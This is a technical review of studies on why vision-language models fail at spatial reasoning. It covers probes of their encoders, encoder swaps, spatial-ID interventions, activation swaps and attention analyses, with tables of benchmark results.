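|---|---|
| Text only | 73.1% |
| Text and an image of random noise | 61.5% |
| Text and the matching picture | 58.8% |
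| Picture only | 47.1% |
| Text and a picture that did not match it | 41.6% |

The model could count rabbits and find cells when the grid was given as text, so its failures with the picture came mostly from reading the grid from the image. Training with pictures had even raised its score on text, from 62.1% to 73.1%.

Adding the matching picture lowered the score by 14 points, although the text already contained everything the model needed. Five of the six models did better on the grid without the picture. Wang and colleagues conclude that models depend little on the image when the text is sufficient, and on a maze puzzle the wrong picture did little harm. On the grid, though, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B scored 17 points lower with the wrong picture than with the matching one, so it must have been using some information from the pictures, but not well enough to help.

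The text version is easier than the image version because a person has already named every cell and put the cells in order. A higher score on the text version therefore shows that the model can reason about the layout once it has it, but not whether the lower score on images comes from the encoder, the connector or the language model's use of the visual tokens.

Text can also be harder than a picture. In a map puzzle, the text gives relations in pairs, such as one shop being southeast of another, and the model has to combine them, while a person looking at the map sees the answer at once. Most models scored close to chance on both the text and picture versions of the map and maze puzzles. When a model fails both versions, the test can't show where the failure occurs.

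The models in that study are now very old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Commercial models from 2026 also did much better on questions about imagined changes to real rooms when they received the objects' positions as text.

### Taking the picture away

If a question can't be answered without the picture, a model that isn't shown it should score no better than chance. If it scores better, it is guessing well or the question contains clues to the answer.

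In October 2026, researchers published a test using objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, with each object shown from two opposite sides. They also ran the test without images on three of their models. All three answered 3 to every question about how many floors of an object were visible, and scored 43%. The models also gave one fixed answer throughout a two-option task about connected colours, and scored 51%.

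A test's answer format can inflate its scores. The researchers turned one of their tasks, counting all the blocks in an object, into a multiple-choice question in which the correct number was always the third of five options. The 12 open models scored 39 points higher on average than they did with free answers. Gemma4-31B scored 100% without any picture by picking the third option every time. Shuffling the options would have prevented this.

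A model's answers might change when it is shown a plain grey image simply because the image is unusual. *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, which used grey rectangles to test spatial relations, therefore repeated its test with black images, noise, scrambled patches, and real photographs from other questions. This table gives results for three of the conditions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The score averages the accuracy on each of the two possible answers, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

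| Relation | Right photograph | Grey image | Photograph from another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Above or below | 69.8% | 70.3% | 68.6% |
| In front or behind | 31.6% | 46.3% | 45.7% |

Photographs from other questions gave nearly the same scores as the grey image, and the other replacements led to the same conclusion about each relation. The earlier results therefore do not come from the grey image being an unusual input.

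With a grey rectangle as the image, the model scored 70% on above and below. It strongly favoured "above", getting about 99% of the questions right where that was the answer and about 40% of the others. This bias alone would have produced a score of 50% on this measure, so the wording of the questions must have given away part of the answer. The names of the objects are the likely source, since a lamp is usually above a table and a rug is usually below it.

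Removing the picture shows whether a model's answers depend on it, but not where the information was lost. If the score stays the same, the picture plays no part in the answers. The encoder could still have recorded everything correctly, and checking this requires examining the model's internal representations.

### Reading a coloured grid from the encoder

*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) compared models' answers about a picture with what a probe can recover from their encoders. The picture is a square grid of solid colours, always 512 by 512 pixels, and a key assigns a number to each colour, such as 0 for white, 1 for red and 2 for blue. The model has to write out the grid as rows of numbers, so a top row of white, red, red becomes 0, 1, 1.

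The task requires no world knowledge or interpretation. Answers are scored by whether the whole grid matches exactly and by the share of cells that are correct. With three colours, random guessing gets about a third of the cells right. This table gives both scores, exact match first, for four commercial models on 300 grids of each size.

| Model | 6×6 | 9×9 | 12×12 | 20×20 | 32×32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
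| Gemini-3-Pro | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 47.3 / 84.3 | 0 / 35.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 99.0 / 100 | 97.3 / 100 | 69.7 / 99.2 | 0 / 87.8 | 0 / 38.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 97.3 / 100 | 94.3 / 100 | 0 / 64.4 | 0 / 34.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.3 / 99.9 | 0 / 65.6 | 0 / 41.5 | 0 / 33.7 | 0 / 0 |

GPT-5-mini got 97.3% of 36-cell grids completely right, but none of the 81-cell grids. The drop is too large to come only from longer answers having more chances for error. If the model had kept its 99.9% accuracy per cell, it would still have gotten about nine in ten of the larger grids completely right, but it got a third of their cells wrong.

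Gemini-3-Flash's errors on the 12 by 12 grids were clustered in some of the grids. It got 99.2% of the cells right. If each of the 144 cells had the same independent chance of being right, about 31% of the grids (0.992¹⁴⁴) would have been perfect, but 69.7% were. The average across all grids was 1.15 wrong cells, so the grids with errors averaged nearly four each.

The clustering is much stronger for Gemini-3-Pro on the 20 by 20 grids. It got 47.3% of the grids perfectly right and 84.3% of all cells, so the grids with mistakes had only about 70% of their cells right, or roughly 120 errors each. Gemini-3-Flash got a higher share of cells right at this size but no perfect grids, so Pro is the better choice when the whole table must be correct.

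This looks like what happens when someone copying a long table skips a cell and carries on. The positions of the errors support this comparison. The two small open models that Zhang and colleagues tested, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, became less accurate towards the right and bottom of the grid, following the order in which they wrote the cells. GPT-5-mini stayed fairly accurate only in the top left corner, and GPT-5.2's errors on the 20 by 20 grids formed horizontal stripes.

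GPT-5-mini's score of 0% on the largest grids in the table probably doesn't measure its vision, since random answers would get 33% of the cells right. The scoring program most likely could not read its answers. The researchers describe a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, and 1,024 cells with a comma after each would use about that many.

### What the probe recovered

Zhang and colleagues then took the vision encoders out of the two open models and trained a probe on each, leaving the encoders unchanged. They resized the encoder's 32 × 32 grid of patches to match the colour grid, so that each cell had its own list of numbers. A small network, the same one for every cell, then predicted the cell's colour from that list. They trained the network on 8,000 grids and tested it on 10,000 others.

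| Grid, three colours | InternVL3.5-8B, its answers | Qwen3-VL-8B, its answers | InternVL3.5-8B, probe | Qwen3-VL-8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 97.9% | 69.6% | | |
| 12×12 | 35.7% | 34.6% | | |
| 20×20 | | | 100% | 99.9% |
| 32×32 | | | 100% | 100% |
| 48×48 | | | 98.8% | 72.3% |
| 64×64 | | | 69.3% | 54.8% |

The models' accuracy had fallen to chance on grids of 144 cells, while the probes read grids of 1,024 cells without a mistake. A model's readout gap is the difference between what a probe recovers from its internal numbers and what appears in its answer. Zhang and colleagues call this gap "digital agnosia", after the condition in which people can see an object but can't recognize it.

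Two other results suggest that the encoder was not what limited these models' accuracy. In the InternVL3.5 family, the 38B model has a much larger encoder than the 14B model, and the probe did slightly better on it, yet the 38B model's own cell accuracy on 12 by 12 grids was lower, at 39.6% compared with 46.2%. In the Qwen3-VL family, the probe did worse on the encoder shared by the 8B and 32B models than on the one in the smaller models, yet Qwen3-VL-32B got 62.4% of the cells right on the same grids, far more than the 8B model.

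The researchers also increased the number of colours from three to ten, which makes the cells harder to tell apart. The probe's score on Qwen's encoder at 48 by 48 fell from 72.3% to 54.4%, but Qwen3-VL-8B's own score on the 6 by 6 grids rose from 69.6% to 82.2%. If the encoder were the limit, the extra colours should have lowered both scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the colours help the model because a more varied grid has more landmarks, so the model is less likely to lose its place.

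The probe reads the encoder's output before the connector merges neighbouring patches, so it can't show whether the connector or the language model lost the grid. The task also requires the model to both see the grid and write a long, repetitive answer. Giving the model the colours as words and asking for the same rows of numbers would test the writing alone.

### Why the patch boundaries matter

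The probe's accuracy fell unevenly as the cells got smaller. It had local peaks at 32 by 32 and 48 by 48, and it was lower on 64 by 64 grids than at some neighbouring sizes, including the slightly denser 65 by 65. These variations come from how the cells line up with the patches, which are 16 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image.

In a 32 by 32 grid, each cell fills exactly one patch, so each patch's list of numbers only has to encode one colour. With 33 cells to a side, cell and patch boundaries no longer line up, and most patches contain parts of several cells. At 48 by 48 the pattern is regular again. Along each row and column, every two patches span three cells and split the middle one, so four of every nine cells lie wholly inside one patch.

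Zhang and colleagues sorted the cells by position. Cells in the interior of a patch were the easiest to recover, followed by those touching a patch's edge and then those crossing a boundary. At 64 by 64, each patch holds exactly four cells, and all of them touch an edge, which puts them in the middle group. A slightly different size produces a mixture of groups, and the interior cells raise the average.

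The example house has the same problem on a small scale. Its window starts at x = 336, on a patch boundary, and ends at x = 360, halfway through the next patch. Moving the whole house four pixels to the right leaves every relation and proportion unchanged, but puts both sides of the window inside patches. A model whose answers change after this move is sensitive to the drawing's position on the canvas, and the check requires one extra picture.

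The grid results also suggest roughly how much of the house an encoder keeps. The window is wider than a patch, so the encoder should preserve its location. It is less certain to preserve the window's exact width, because both probes struggled with cells of 8 pixels, a third of that width. The grid is a harder test than the house, though, because each patch has to encode four random colours, while the edge of a window is one line.

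### Counting blocks of each colour

In the October test of block objects, people outperformed the models by the widest margin at counting the blocks of each colour in an object. An answer was correct only if every count was right. Thirty volunteers answered one question each, and 93.3% were correct. The best of 16 models scored 7.2%. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not GPT-6 Astra.

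Strict marking only partly explains the low scores. On average, the 12 open models gave the correct count for only about a third of the colours present in an object. Asking about each colour separately, with twelve questions per object, raised this share only from 32.5% to 33.2%. Letting the models reason before answering raised their average exact-match score from 0.7% to 1.0%.

The researchers then drew the same blocks as separate flat tiles, each fully visible, without changing the colours or the counts. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. Of its 238 wrong answers on the tiles, 187 differed from the correct one only in calling a gold tile yellow. If gold and yellow count as the same colour, the scores are 89.8% for the tiles and 6.0% for the solid objects.

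The model can name colours and count, but it fails on three-dimensional objects, where some blocks hide others and many appear in both views. It reported an average of 14.9 blocks per object when the true average was 11.4. Counting blocks twice when they appear in both pictures would produce this kind of error, although the researchers did not test this directly. The tiles removed the hidden faces, the second view and the crowding all at once, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them matters most.

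A probe's failure is little evidence that an encoder has lost information, because the probe may be too weak or too poorly trained to find it. On this task, a probe trained on 100 objects, using the average of all of a picture's patches, recovered at most 3.5% of the exact counts, no better than the models. A probe that could pick out individual patches and was trained on 800 objects recovered 61.7% of the counts from the encoder of Qwen3.5-27B.

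The researchers also ran the better probe after the connector, on the visual tokens that the language model receives, and it scored 65.0%. The connector had not lost the counts, so the model's own score of 3.0% must come from what happens afterwards.

### A trained probe and an untrained model

A weakness of both probe studies is that the probe was trained on the task and the model was not. The probe for the coloured grids learned from 8,000 examples with the same colours and layout as the test, while the models were given the task for the first time in the prompt. A readout gap could therefore come from information the language model can't access, a skill it was never taught, or both.

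To address this, the block researchers also trained the language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on the same 800 objects they had used to train the probe, keeping the encoder and connector frozen. Its score on new objects rose from 3.0% to 68.6%, slightly above the probe's 65.0%. The readout gap, which is the probe's score minus the model's, went from 62 points to about minus 4.

This answers half of the objection. The visual tokens did contain the counts, in a form the language model could learn to use, so the gap was not an artifact of the probe. Nothing in the model's design prevented it from counting the blocks, but it had not learned to, and a few hundred examples were enough to teach it. Calling such a gap a blindness, as the word "agnosia" suggests, makes it sound more permanent than it is.

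This result covers one model and one task, and the practice objects came from the same generator as the test objects. For the coloured grids, the comparison is still between a probe trained on 8,000 examples and a model given none. Fine-tuning might close that gap too, but keeping track of position across hundreds of cells might be harder to teach than counting a dozen blocks.

The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model which colours were the most common in an object, which can be worked out from the model's own counts. It answered correctly 35.0% of the time from the pictures, but 74.2% of the time when they gave it the counts it had produced, as text and without the pictures.

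| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, naming the most common colours | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| From the pictures | 35.0% |
| From its own counts, as text | 74.2% |
| From the true counts, as text | 99.0% |

Even for objects whose blocks it had counted perfectly, the fine-tuned model named the right colours only 40.8% of the time from the pictures, compared with 99.4% from its counts. It can count and pick the largest number from a list, but it does not count unless the question asks for counts. Fine-tuning had taught it to answer one question, which hardly helped it answer another that depends on the same facts.

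A model may therefore give the correct sizes of the house's door and window but still answer incorrectly when asked which is taller. This is a reason to test related questions separately.

### When a probe finds something the model does not use

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it or that it came from the picture. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* trained probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations at the point where it starts to answer. Of the three probes, the one for above and below scored highest, at 94%, yet this was the relation for which the picture made no difference to the model's answers.

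The model's default towards "above", which the paper says the probe read, can't fully explain the result, because a default is the same for every question and can't tell a probe which ones have "below" as their answer. The probe must have used something that differs between the questions. This could be the picture or the names of the objects, since the model has processed the whole question by that point. Training the same probe on the numbers the model produces with a grey image would help to separate the two.

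A probe on the encoder avoids part of this problem because the encoder doesn't receive the question. Probes trained on the averaged values of the image tokens scored only 59% to 67% on the three relations, but averaging may have removed much of the detail, as it did with the blocks.

Changing the model's internal numbers is a stronger test than only reading them, but it can mislead in the same way. Adjusting them along the direction for above and below raised the model's accuracy from 59% to 79%. The same adjustment helped almost as much with the grey image, so the gain was not good evidence that it had recovered hidden spatial knowledge.

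The study tested 14 models from six families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The more capable ones showed the same pattern, in which left and right depended on the picture, above and below depended on expectation, and depth was reversed.

### Changing one part and training again

The remaining test is to replace one part of the model and keep the rest the same. If the new model does better, the old part was limiting performance. Alam and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, whose image encoder is CLIP. They trained versions with SigLIP, its successor SigLIP2, and AIMv2, which is trained to generate image patches and text instead of matching images with captions. They trained each version with and without two-dimensional position encoding, using the same language model and training data.

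This table gives percentage scores for CLIP and AIMv2 on seven tests. CountBenchQA and TallyQA test counting, VSR and CV-Bench 2D test spatial relations, TopViewRS uses maps seen from above, GQA has questions that combine several facts about a picture, and MMVP uses pictures chosen because CLIP confuses them.

| Test | CLIP | CLIP, 2D positions | AIMv2 | AIMv2, 2D positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
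| CountBenchQA | 46.8 | 29.0 | 73.9 | 71.9 |
| TallyQA | 70.7 | 65.4 | 71.0 | 69.0 |
| VSR | 55.8 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 49.0 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 43.2 |
| TopViewRS | 38.4 | 28.3 | 33.9 | 33.8 |
| GQA | 33.2 | 34.4 | 32.5 | 32.3 |
| MMVP | 57.7 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 56.0 |

Replacing the CLIP encoder with AIMv2 raised the CountBenchQA score by 27 points but did little for other scores. The unmodified CLIP model scored highest of all eight versions on MMVP, CV-Bench 2D and TopViewRS, although the paper describes AIMv2 as the most consistent improvement over CLIP. There is little evidence that a better encoder helps the model identify where objects are.

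The results for position encoding show a clearer pattern than the paper's word "mixed" suggests. Across the four encoders and seven tests, the two-dimensional version was better in 11 comparisons and worse in 17. It helped every encoder on VSR, by 1 to 4 points, and hurt every encoder on both counting tests and TopViewRS, sometimes badly. So it seems to help a little with relations between two objects but lower scores on some other tests. The paper gives one score for each version and doesn't estimate how much scores would vary if training were repeated, so differences of a point or two mean little.

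Alam, Krishna Murali and colleagues (2026) had already presented the same results in January, in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*. The two papers come from the same team and share a table of spatial scores, so they count as one experiment. In the January paper, the team describes the encoder and the flattening of images into a line as a bottleneck, and begins its conclusion with the gain on CountBenchQA. In the March paper, the team writes that these choices influence a model's spatial abilities but do not fully determine them.

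The results support the March version better. Qwen2.5-VL, a model of similar size with different training data, scored 89.1% on VSR, while the best of the eight model versions scored 60.3%. Swapping the encoder changed the score by a few points at most, so most of the gap of almost 30 points must come from other differences. The January paper warns that its comparison with Qwen2.5-VL is not like for like.

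When swapping in a new part doesn't help, the reason may only be that the part doesn't suit the rest of the training recipe, which stays the same. LLaVA-1.5's training was designed around CLIP, and another encoder might need different data or a longer schedule to perform well. The encoders also differ in size and training data, as well as in method. All the images were 256 by 256 pixels, which limited the fine detail available to every version.

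### Encoder or language model

These experiments seem to conflict. The probes found that encoders keep far more spatial information than models report, which attributes the failures to the later stages. Alam and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the encoder. *Where's the Chicken?* argues that the failures come from the architecture and the training objective rather than the data alone, because they have persisted as models and datasets have grown much larger.

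Part of the disagreement is about what counts as keeping information. A probe tests whether a model trained for the purpose can extract the information, while a swap tests whether a language model can extract it after general training on photographs and captions. An encoder can pass the probe but fail the swap if it stores positions in a form that the language model had little reason to learn.

Training the parts together also changes the encoder. Zhang and colleagues compared the released version of SigLIP2 with the version from Qwen3-VL-8B after joint training. On 32 by 32 grids, the probe got 75.4% of the cells right with the original encoder and 100% with the jointly trained one. Some of the original's weak spots remained at finer grid sizes, in the same places in the picture. So the released encoder loses spatial detail, even though its developers trained it on more than matching images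 to captions, and joint training restores much of that detail.

The results with the blocks are the best evidence against an explanation based on architecture alone. Fine-tuning raised the score from 3.0% to 68.6% without changing the encoder, the connector or the position encoding. But the model succeeded only on the question it had been trained on, which suggests it needs more than additional examples.

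Running both kinds of test on the same models would show more than either test alone. If a probe recovered more information from AIMv2 than from CLIP, AIMv2's better counts would come from a better representation of the image. If it recovered the same amount from both, AIMv2's output would be easier for the language model to use. Alam and colleagues name probing as their next step.

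## Changing a model's internal position signals to see what they cause

A probe can find a fact in a model's internal numbers even if the model never uses it, as the results for above and below suggested. To test whether a model uses a location signal, researchers change the numbers that seem to carry it, leave the others as they are, and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model answers that the door of the example house is left of the window. If changing only the signal for the door's location turns the answer into "right", the answer depended on that signal.

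An answer can also flip because the change disrupted the model's processing in general. Careful experiments therefore also count how often a random change of the same size flips the answer.

### Swapping numbers with a mirror image

A language model processes its tokens in a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2-VL-7B), and each layer updates every token's list of numbers. In a study from January 2026, Kang and colleagues used this to follow a location through the model. They gave a model a photograph and its mirror image with the same question, such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a cat. At one layer they copied some of the tokens' numbers from the mirrored run into the original run, then let the model finish. They measured the effect as

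shift = (P − P_swapped) / (P − P_mirrored),

where P is the probability of the correct word for the original photograph, P_swapped is its probability after the swap, and P_mirrored is the probability of the same word for the mirror image. A shift of 0 means that the swap did nothing. A shift of 1 means that the model answered as if it had seen only the mirror image.

The effect of swapping all image tokens was strong in the early layers and faded in the middle ones. Swapping all words had little effect at first and more in later layers. Swapping only the object names had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers. So the location information seems to pass from the image tokens to the words "dog" and "cat", and then spread to the rest of the text.

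As a control, the researchers swapped in numbers from a recoloured photograph instead of a mirrored one. The shifts ranged from about −20 to 20 with no clear pattern. Recolouring hardly changes a left-right answer, so the formula divides by a number close to zero, and we can learn little else from this control.

### Isolating the signal for one location

Kang and colleagues then isolated the part of a word's activations that encodes location, which they call a spatial ID. They placed each computer-rendered object in every cell of a 4 by 4 grid in turn, on natural backgrounds, and recorded the activations for the object's name at a chosen layer.

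For a door, this gives 16 lists of numbers for the word "door", one for each cell. The average of the 16 lists contains what they share, such as the meaning of the word. Subtracting it leaves what changes with location:

Δₒ(i, j) = φₒ(i, j) − φ̄ₒ

Here φₒ(i, j) is the list for the name of object o when the object is in column i and row j, and φ̄ₒ is the average over all cells. Averaging the result over N objects gives one spatial ID for each cell:

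Δ(i, j) = (1/N) Σₒ Δₒ(i, j)

Suppose one of the model's internal numbers for "door" is 7, 8, 9 and 10 as the door moves through the four columns, and the same number for "window" is 2, 3, 4 and 5. Subtracting each object's average (8.5 for the door and 3.5 for the window) leaves −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for both. The result shows how far to the right an object is, whatever the object.

When plotted, the 16 spatial IDs formed a rough grid, and the words "left" and "right" each lay nearer the IDs for their own side. In some models the horizontal and vertical directions overlapped, so those models may mix up the two.

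To make the model treat an object as being somewhere else, the researchers added the ID of one cell to the object's name and subtracted the ID of the cell in the mirrored column:

new list = old list + Δ(i, j) − Δ(3 − i, j),

with the columns numbered from 0 to 3. On 100 real photographs, adding the ID of the rightmost column made "right" more likely and "left" less likely, whatever the correct answer was. Shifting an object's ID also changed answers about whether it was near or far from another object, and whether it was between two others.

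The largest test covered 11 open models. For each photograph, the researchers added the IDs most likely to reverse the answer and counted a flip when the wrong word became more probable than the right one. The median flip rate across models was about 64%, compared with 29.5% for random changes of the same size.

The random changes flipped many answers, probably because they were large. The researchers scaled each ID to five times the magnitude of the word's list of numbers. They argue that subtracting the opposite ID brings the magnitude back down, but IDs from opposite sides point in roughly opposite directions, so subtracting one should make the change larger. The 35-point gap between the two medians is better evidence than the 64% alone.

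Adding IDs to the objects' names had the strongest effect. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, this flipped 81% of answers, while adding the same IDs to the words "left" and "right" flipped 48%. For LLaVA with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 46% and 26%.

### Depth and the errors of two models

The spatial IDs come from a flat grid, so they may not represent depth. Kang and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5, using IDs that differed only in height. The IDs that made "above" more likely also made "in front" more likely and "behind" less likely. The model seems to have no separate depth signal and to use height instead.

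A figure caption in the paper pairs "above" with "front", as the intervention does, but the text says that the word "above" falls near "behind". Things farther away on a table or floor usually appear higher in a photograph, so a model that treated "higher" as "behind" would often be right, and one that treated it as "in front" would often get depth backwards. Several models score worse than guessing on front and behind, but the LLaVA experiment is too small to show that confusing "higher" with "in front" is the reason.

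The researchers also used spatial IDs to find where LLaVA-1.5 and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision go wrong. They first compared the location recorded in each object's name with the object's true location. When the models answered wrongly, the recorded locations tended to be wrong too, so the last stage, which turns locations into an answer, was probably working.

Next they blurred either the object in question or other parts of the picture. On the questions LLaVA got wrong, its answers depended more on the other parts, which the researchers attribute to the vision encoder failing to detect the object. Llama showed no such difference, so they think its weak point is later, where information passes from the image tokens to the words. LLaVA would also show this pattern if its encoder detected the object but the language model took the location from the wrong patches, so the blurring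 test does not establish that the encoder is the cause.

A third test added the correct IDs directly to the objects' names. LLaVA's accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the IDs were added at the first layer, and Llama's rose by about 1 point when they were added at the middle layers. LLaVA's language model can evidently use a correct location when given one. Llama's gain is too small to show where its errors arise, partly because Llama already did better on these pictures.

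Fine-tuning results from another small model, Qwen2-2B, give some support to the idea that the encoder is at fault. Kang and colleagues trained only parts of its last six encoder blocks, and its accuracy on left-right photographs rose from 77% to 85%. When the training also rewarded the model for forming the correct spatial IDs, accuracy reached 91% in the same number of steps.

### A signal spread across the background

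In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the location signal. A typical picture has a red, a green and a blue square in a row, and the model has to complete the sentence "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". Guessing would be right a third of the time.

Probes trained to identify whether a visual token belonged to the left, middle or right square were almost perfect on new pictures. On the empty background, they also labelled the space above and below the left square "left". The location signal formed vertical strips across the picture, and horizontal strips when the squares stood in a column.

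The strips probably come from the encoder's position encoding. Gemma 3's encoder adds a position signal to every patch at the start, and the strips are present before any attention takes place. Qwen2-VL's encoder adds position information only through attention, and its strips form over the first five to ten layers.

To test whether the model uses the strips, the researchers took a second picture with the red square on the right. They replaced the left strip of the first picture with the right strip of the second, and the right strip of the first with the left strip of the second. The red square was still in the left-hand tokens, but those tokens now carried the encoder's signal for "right". The model's answer changed from red to blue. When the researchers swapped only the tokens of the squares and not the background, the answer did not reliably change.

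The two swaps also differ in size. In the Qwen models, a square covers 2 by 2 tokens and a strip is 4 tokens wide on a 12 by 12 grid, so swapping two strips replaces about two thirds of the picture. Swapping the narrower strips in Gemma 3 also changed answers about left and right, but swapping them in the encoder's output did not change answers about above and below.

The language model can also compute the order itself. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's order signal by replacing each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, still well above guessing. With the encoder's signal gone, swapping only the squares' tokens in the middle layers did change the answers. The language model had built an order signal in those tokens, which it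 must have derived from their positions in its input.

This second signal records only the order of the squares. The encoder's signal records both their order and their place on the canvas, so a probe can recognize the leftmost of three squares even if the rightmost square in another picture is in the same spot.

Four of the five models relied mainly on the encoder. In the fifth, Pixtral-12B, the language model appears to construct the order with little help from the encoder. The paper suggests that this is why Pixtral scored only 55% on the squares. But on real photographs it scored 90%, far higher than Gemma 3 4B (53%) and Qwen2-VL-2B (60%), which get the signal from their encoders. Relying on the language model for the order therefore seems not to reduce accuracy much on ordinary pictures.

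### Strengthening the signal

If a weak encoder signal causes errors, strengthening it should correct some of them. To test this, Cui and colleagues added the directions their probes had learned to every visual token. They used photographs of two objects and asked each question twice, once with the options in each order. Both answers had to be right, so guessing would score 25%.

| What the researchers did | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
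|---|---|---|
| No change | 52.7% | 60.0% |
| Best strength chosen for each question | 72% | 82% |
| One strength, assuming that right answers stay right | 65% | 77% |
| One strength, every question asked again | 53.6% | 70.9% |
| Step-by-step prompt instead, every question asked again | 46.4% | 75.2% |

The second row is the paper's main result. The change corrected 40% of Gemma's errors and 54.5% of Qwen's, compared with about 10% and 13% for random directions, but choosing its strength requires knowing the right answer. The fourth row shows what a user would get. Gemma gained less than one point because the change also broke 18.5% of its previously correct answers. Qwen gained 11 points, but a prompt to reason step by step helped it more.

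The published formula adds the same numbers to every visual token, so the differences between tokens don't change. This makes it unclear how the formula strengthens the signal for order, as the paper says it does. The comparison with random directions shows only that these directions affect spatial answers. Larger models left little room for a test like this, since Qwen3-VL-8B already answered 98.6% of the questions correctly.

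### Where the two accounts agree and conflict

In both accounts, the location signal begins in the image tokens and the language model carries it to the answer. Kang and colleagues found that a linear formula based on the encoder's or the model's position encodings explained 85% to 90% of the variation in spatial IDs in three models. This fits the finding that the encoder is the main source of the location signal.

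The two papers give conflicting accounts of how words pick up an object's location. Kang and colleagues propose, in what they call a highly simplified sketch, that the word "door" attends to the image patches that show the door and copies the position signal from them. If that were the full mechanism, swapping only the object's tokens should be enough to change the answer. Cui and colleagues found that it usually isn't, so the words must also draw on the background or on how the object's tokens compare with those around them.

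The two studies also differ on how long the image tokens matter. In the mirror experiment, their influence faded in the middle layers, but in Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping strips changed the answer as late as layer 24 of 28. This may be because the studies asked different questions. To say whether the dog is left or right of the cat, a model needs only the two locations, but to name the colour of the square on the left, it has to find the location and then go back to the image for the colour.

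Another experiment by Cui and colleagues supports this explanation. They copied the activations of the last token before the answer from one question to another with different colours. When they copied them at layers 20 to 22, the model named the colour of the square at the copied position in its own picture, such as the third square. When they copied them at layer 23 or later, it named the colour from the other picture. The model had first identified the square's position and then retrieved its colour.

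Neither study shows that the encoder causes most errors. Cui and colleagues traced the signal in questions that the models had answered correctly, and the part that supplies most of the signal may not be the part that fails. The probes on coloured grids and blocks found much more information in the encoder than the models reported, which means the loss happened later.

### When a location reaches the answer

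A model can encode an object's location internally and have a working pathway from that encoding to its answer, yet not use the pathway for a particular prompt. Wang and Xu tested this in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (August 2026) on ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to choose from four lettered options which quarter of a photograph contained an object.

The method extends the spatial IDs. For each quarter of the picture, the researchers averaged the model's internal numbers for the object's name. They then added five times the difference between two of these averages to the numbers for the name, and measured how often the model switched to the intended letter, minus the rate for random changes of equal size. They calculated the averages from photographs they did not test.

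When the prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, the change flipped answers in every model. At each model's best layer, the flip rate was 8 to 33 percentage points higher than with random changes. Changes in the first few layers had almost no effect, although the location was already detectable there. Adding the wrong kind of direction, or adding the right direction to an unrelated word, also had almost no effect.

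With the prompt "Let's think step by step", the effect at the object's name fell below one percentage point in eight of the ten models. When the prompt asked the model to look at the image and describe where it saw the object before answering, the effect returned in all ten. Wang and Xu conclude that the location directly affects the answer when the model describes the picture first, but not when it reasons in words.

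The measurement exaggerates the effect of the step-by-step prompt because it uses the probabilities of the four letters right after the prompt, when a model told to think step by step is about to write a sentence. Wang and Xu therefore let three of the models write their reasoning and measured again just before the letter. This time, the change to the object's name raised the score of the intended letter, so the location still affected the answer, but later in the response.

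The result is the same for complete answers. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, InternVL3-14B and Gemma 3 12B answered reasonably well after step-by-step reasoning, and changing the object's name still lowered their accuracy by 13 to 16 points. They also chose the intended letter 6 to 12 points more often than after a random change. Other models did so badly after reasoning that this check is not very informative for them. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 9.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because many of its answers hit the 128-token limit before it gave a letter.

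Location information also moves from one token to another across the model's layers. In InternVL3-8B, changing the signal at the object's name worked best at layer 12, and changing it at the last token before the answer worked best at layer 20. Most of the models showed a similar pattern, which fits the path from the image to the names to the end of the text that the mirror experiment suggested.

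A large effect on probabilities doesn't always change a model's answer. Janus-Pro-7B had the largest effect of any model, at 40 percentage points with the prompt to describe the picture. But when it wrote complete answers, changing the object's name moved its accuracy by less than 3 points with any prompt. The change affected the letters' probabilities right after the prompt, but the complete answers seem to have depended on something else.

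### Where models direct their attention

Other researchers attribute spatial errors to a model's attention, which may give too little weight to the image or focus on the wrong part of it.

In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-1.5 on the What's Up photographs. Image tokens made up about 90% of the input but received only about 10% of the attention. Raising the attention to all image tokens by the same amount did not improve accuracy, so the problem was not just too little attention to the image.

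The location of the model's attention mattered more. The researchers used an object detector to mark the two objects in each photograph and measured how far the attention overlapped with them. At the 17th layer, the overlap was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time. The researchers then sharpened the attention when the model was confident in its answer and spread it more evenly when the model was not. This raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points on some tests.

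*Seeing but Not Believing*, a 2026 study of major model families, found that models often attend to the right part of a picture even when they answer wrongly. The two results are compatible if attending to the right place is necessary but not sufficient. After attending to both objects, the model still has to extract their positions and match each position to the right name.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) tested whether models fail to extract positions because the numbers for a patch's content obscure its position signal. Scaling down the content numbers improved spatial reasoning without harming object recognition. So the signal may be present, as the probes found, but too weak for the language model to use.

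Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads. In *Attention in Space*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that specialize in spatial tasks and found fewer than specialize in other abilities. They suggest that this scarcity limits models' spatial reasoning.

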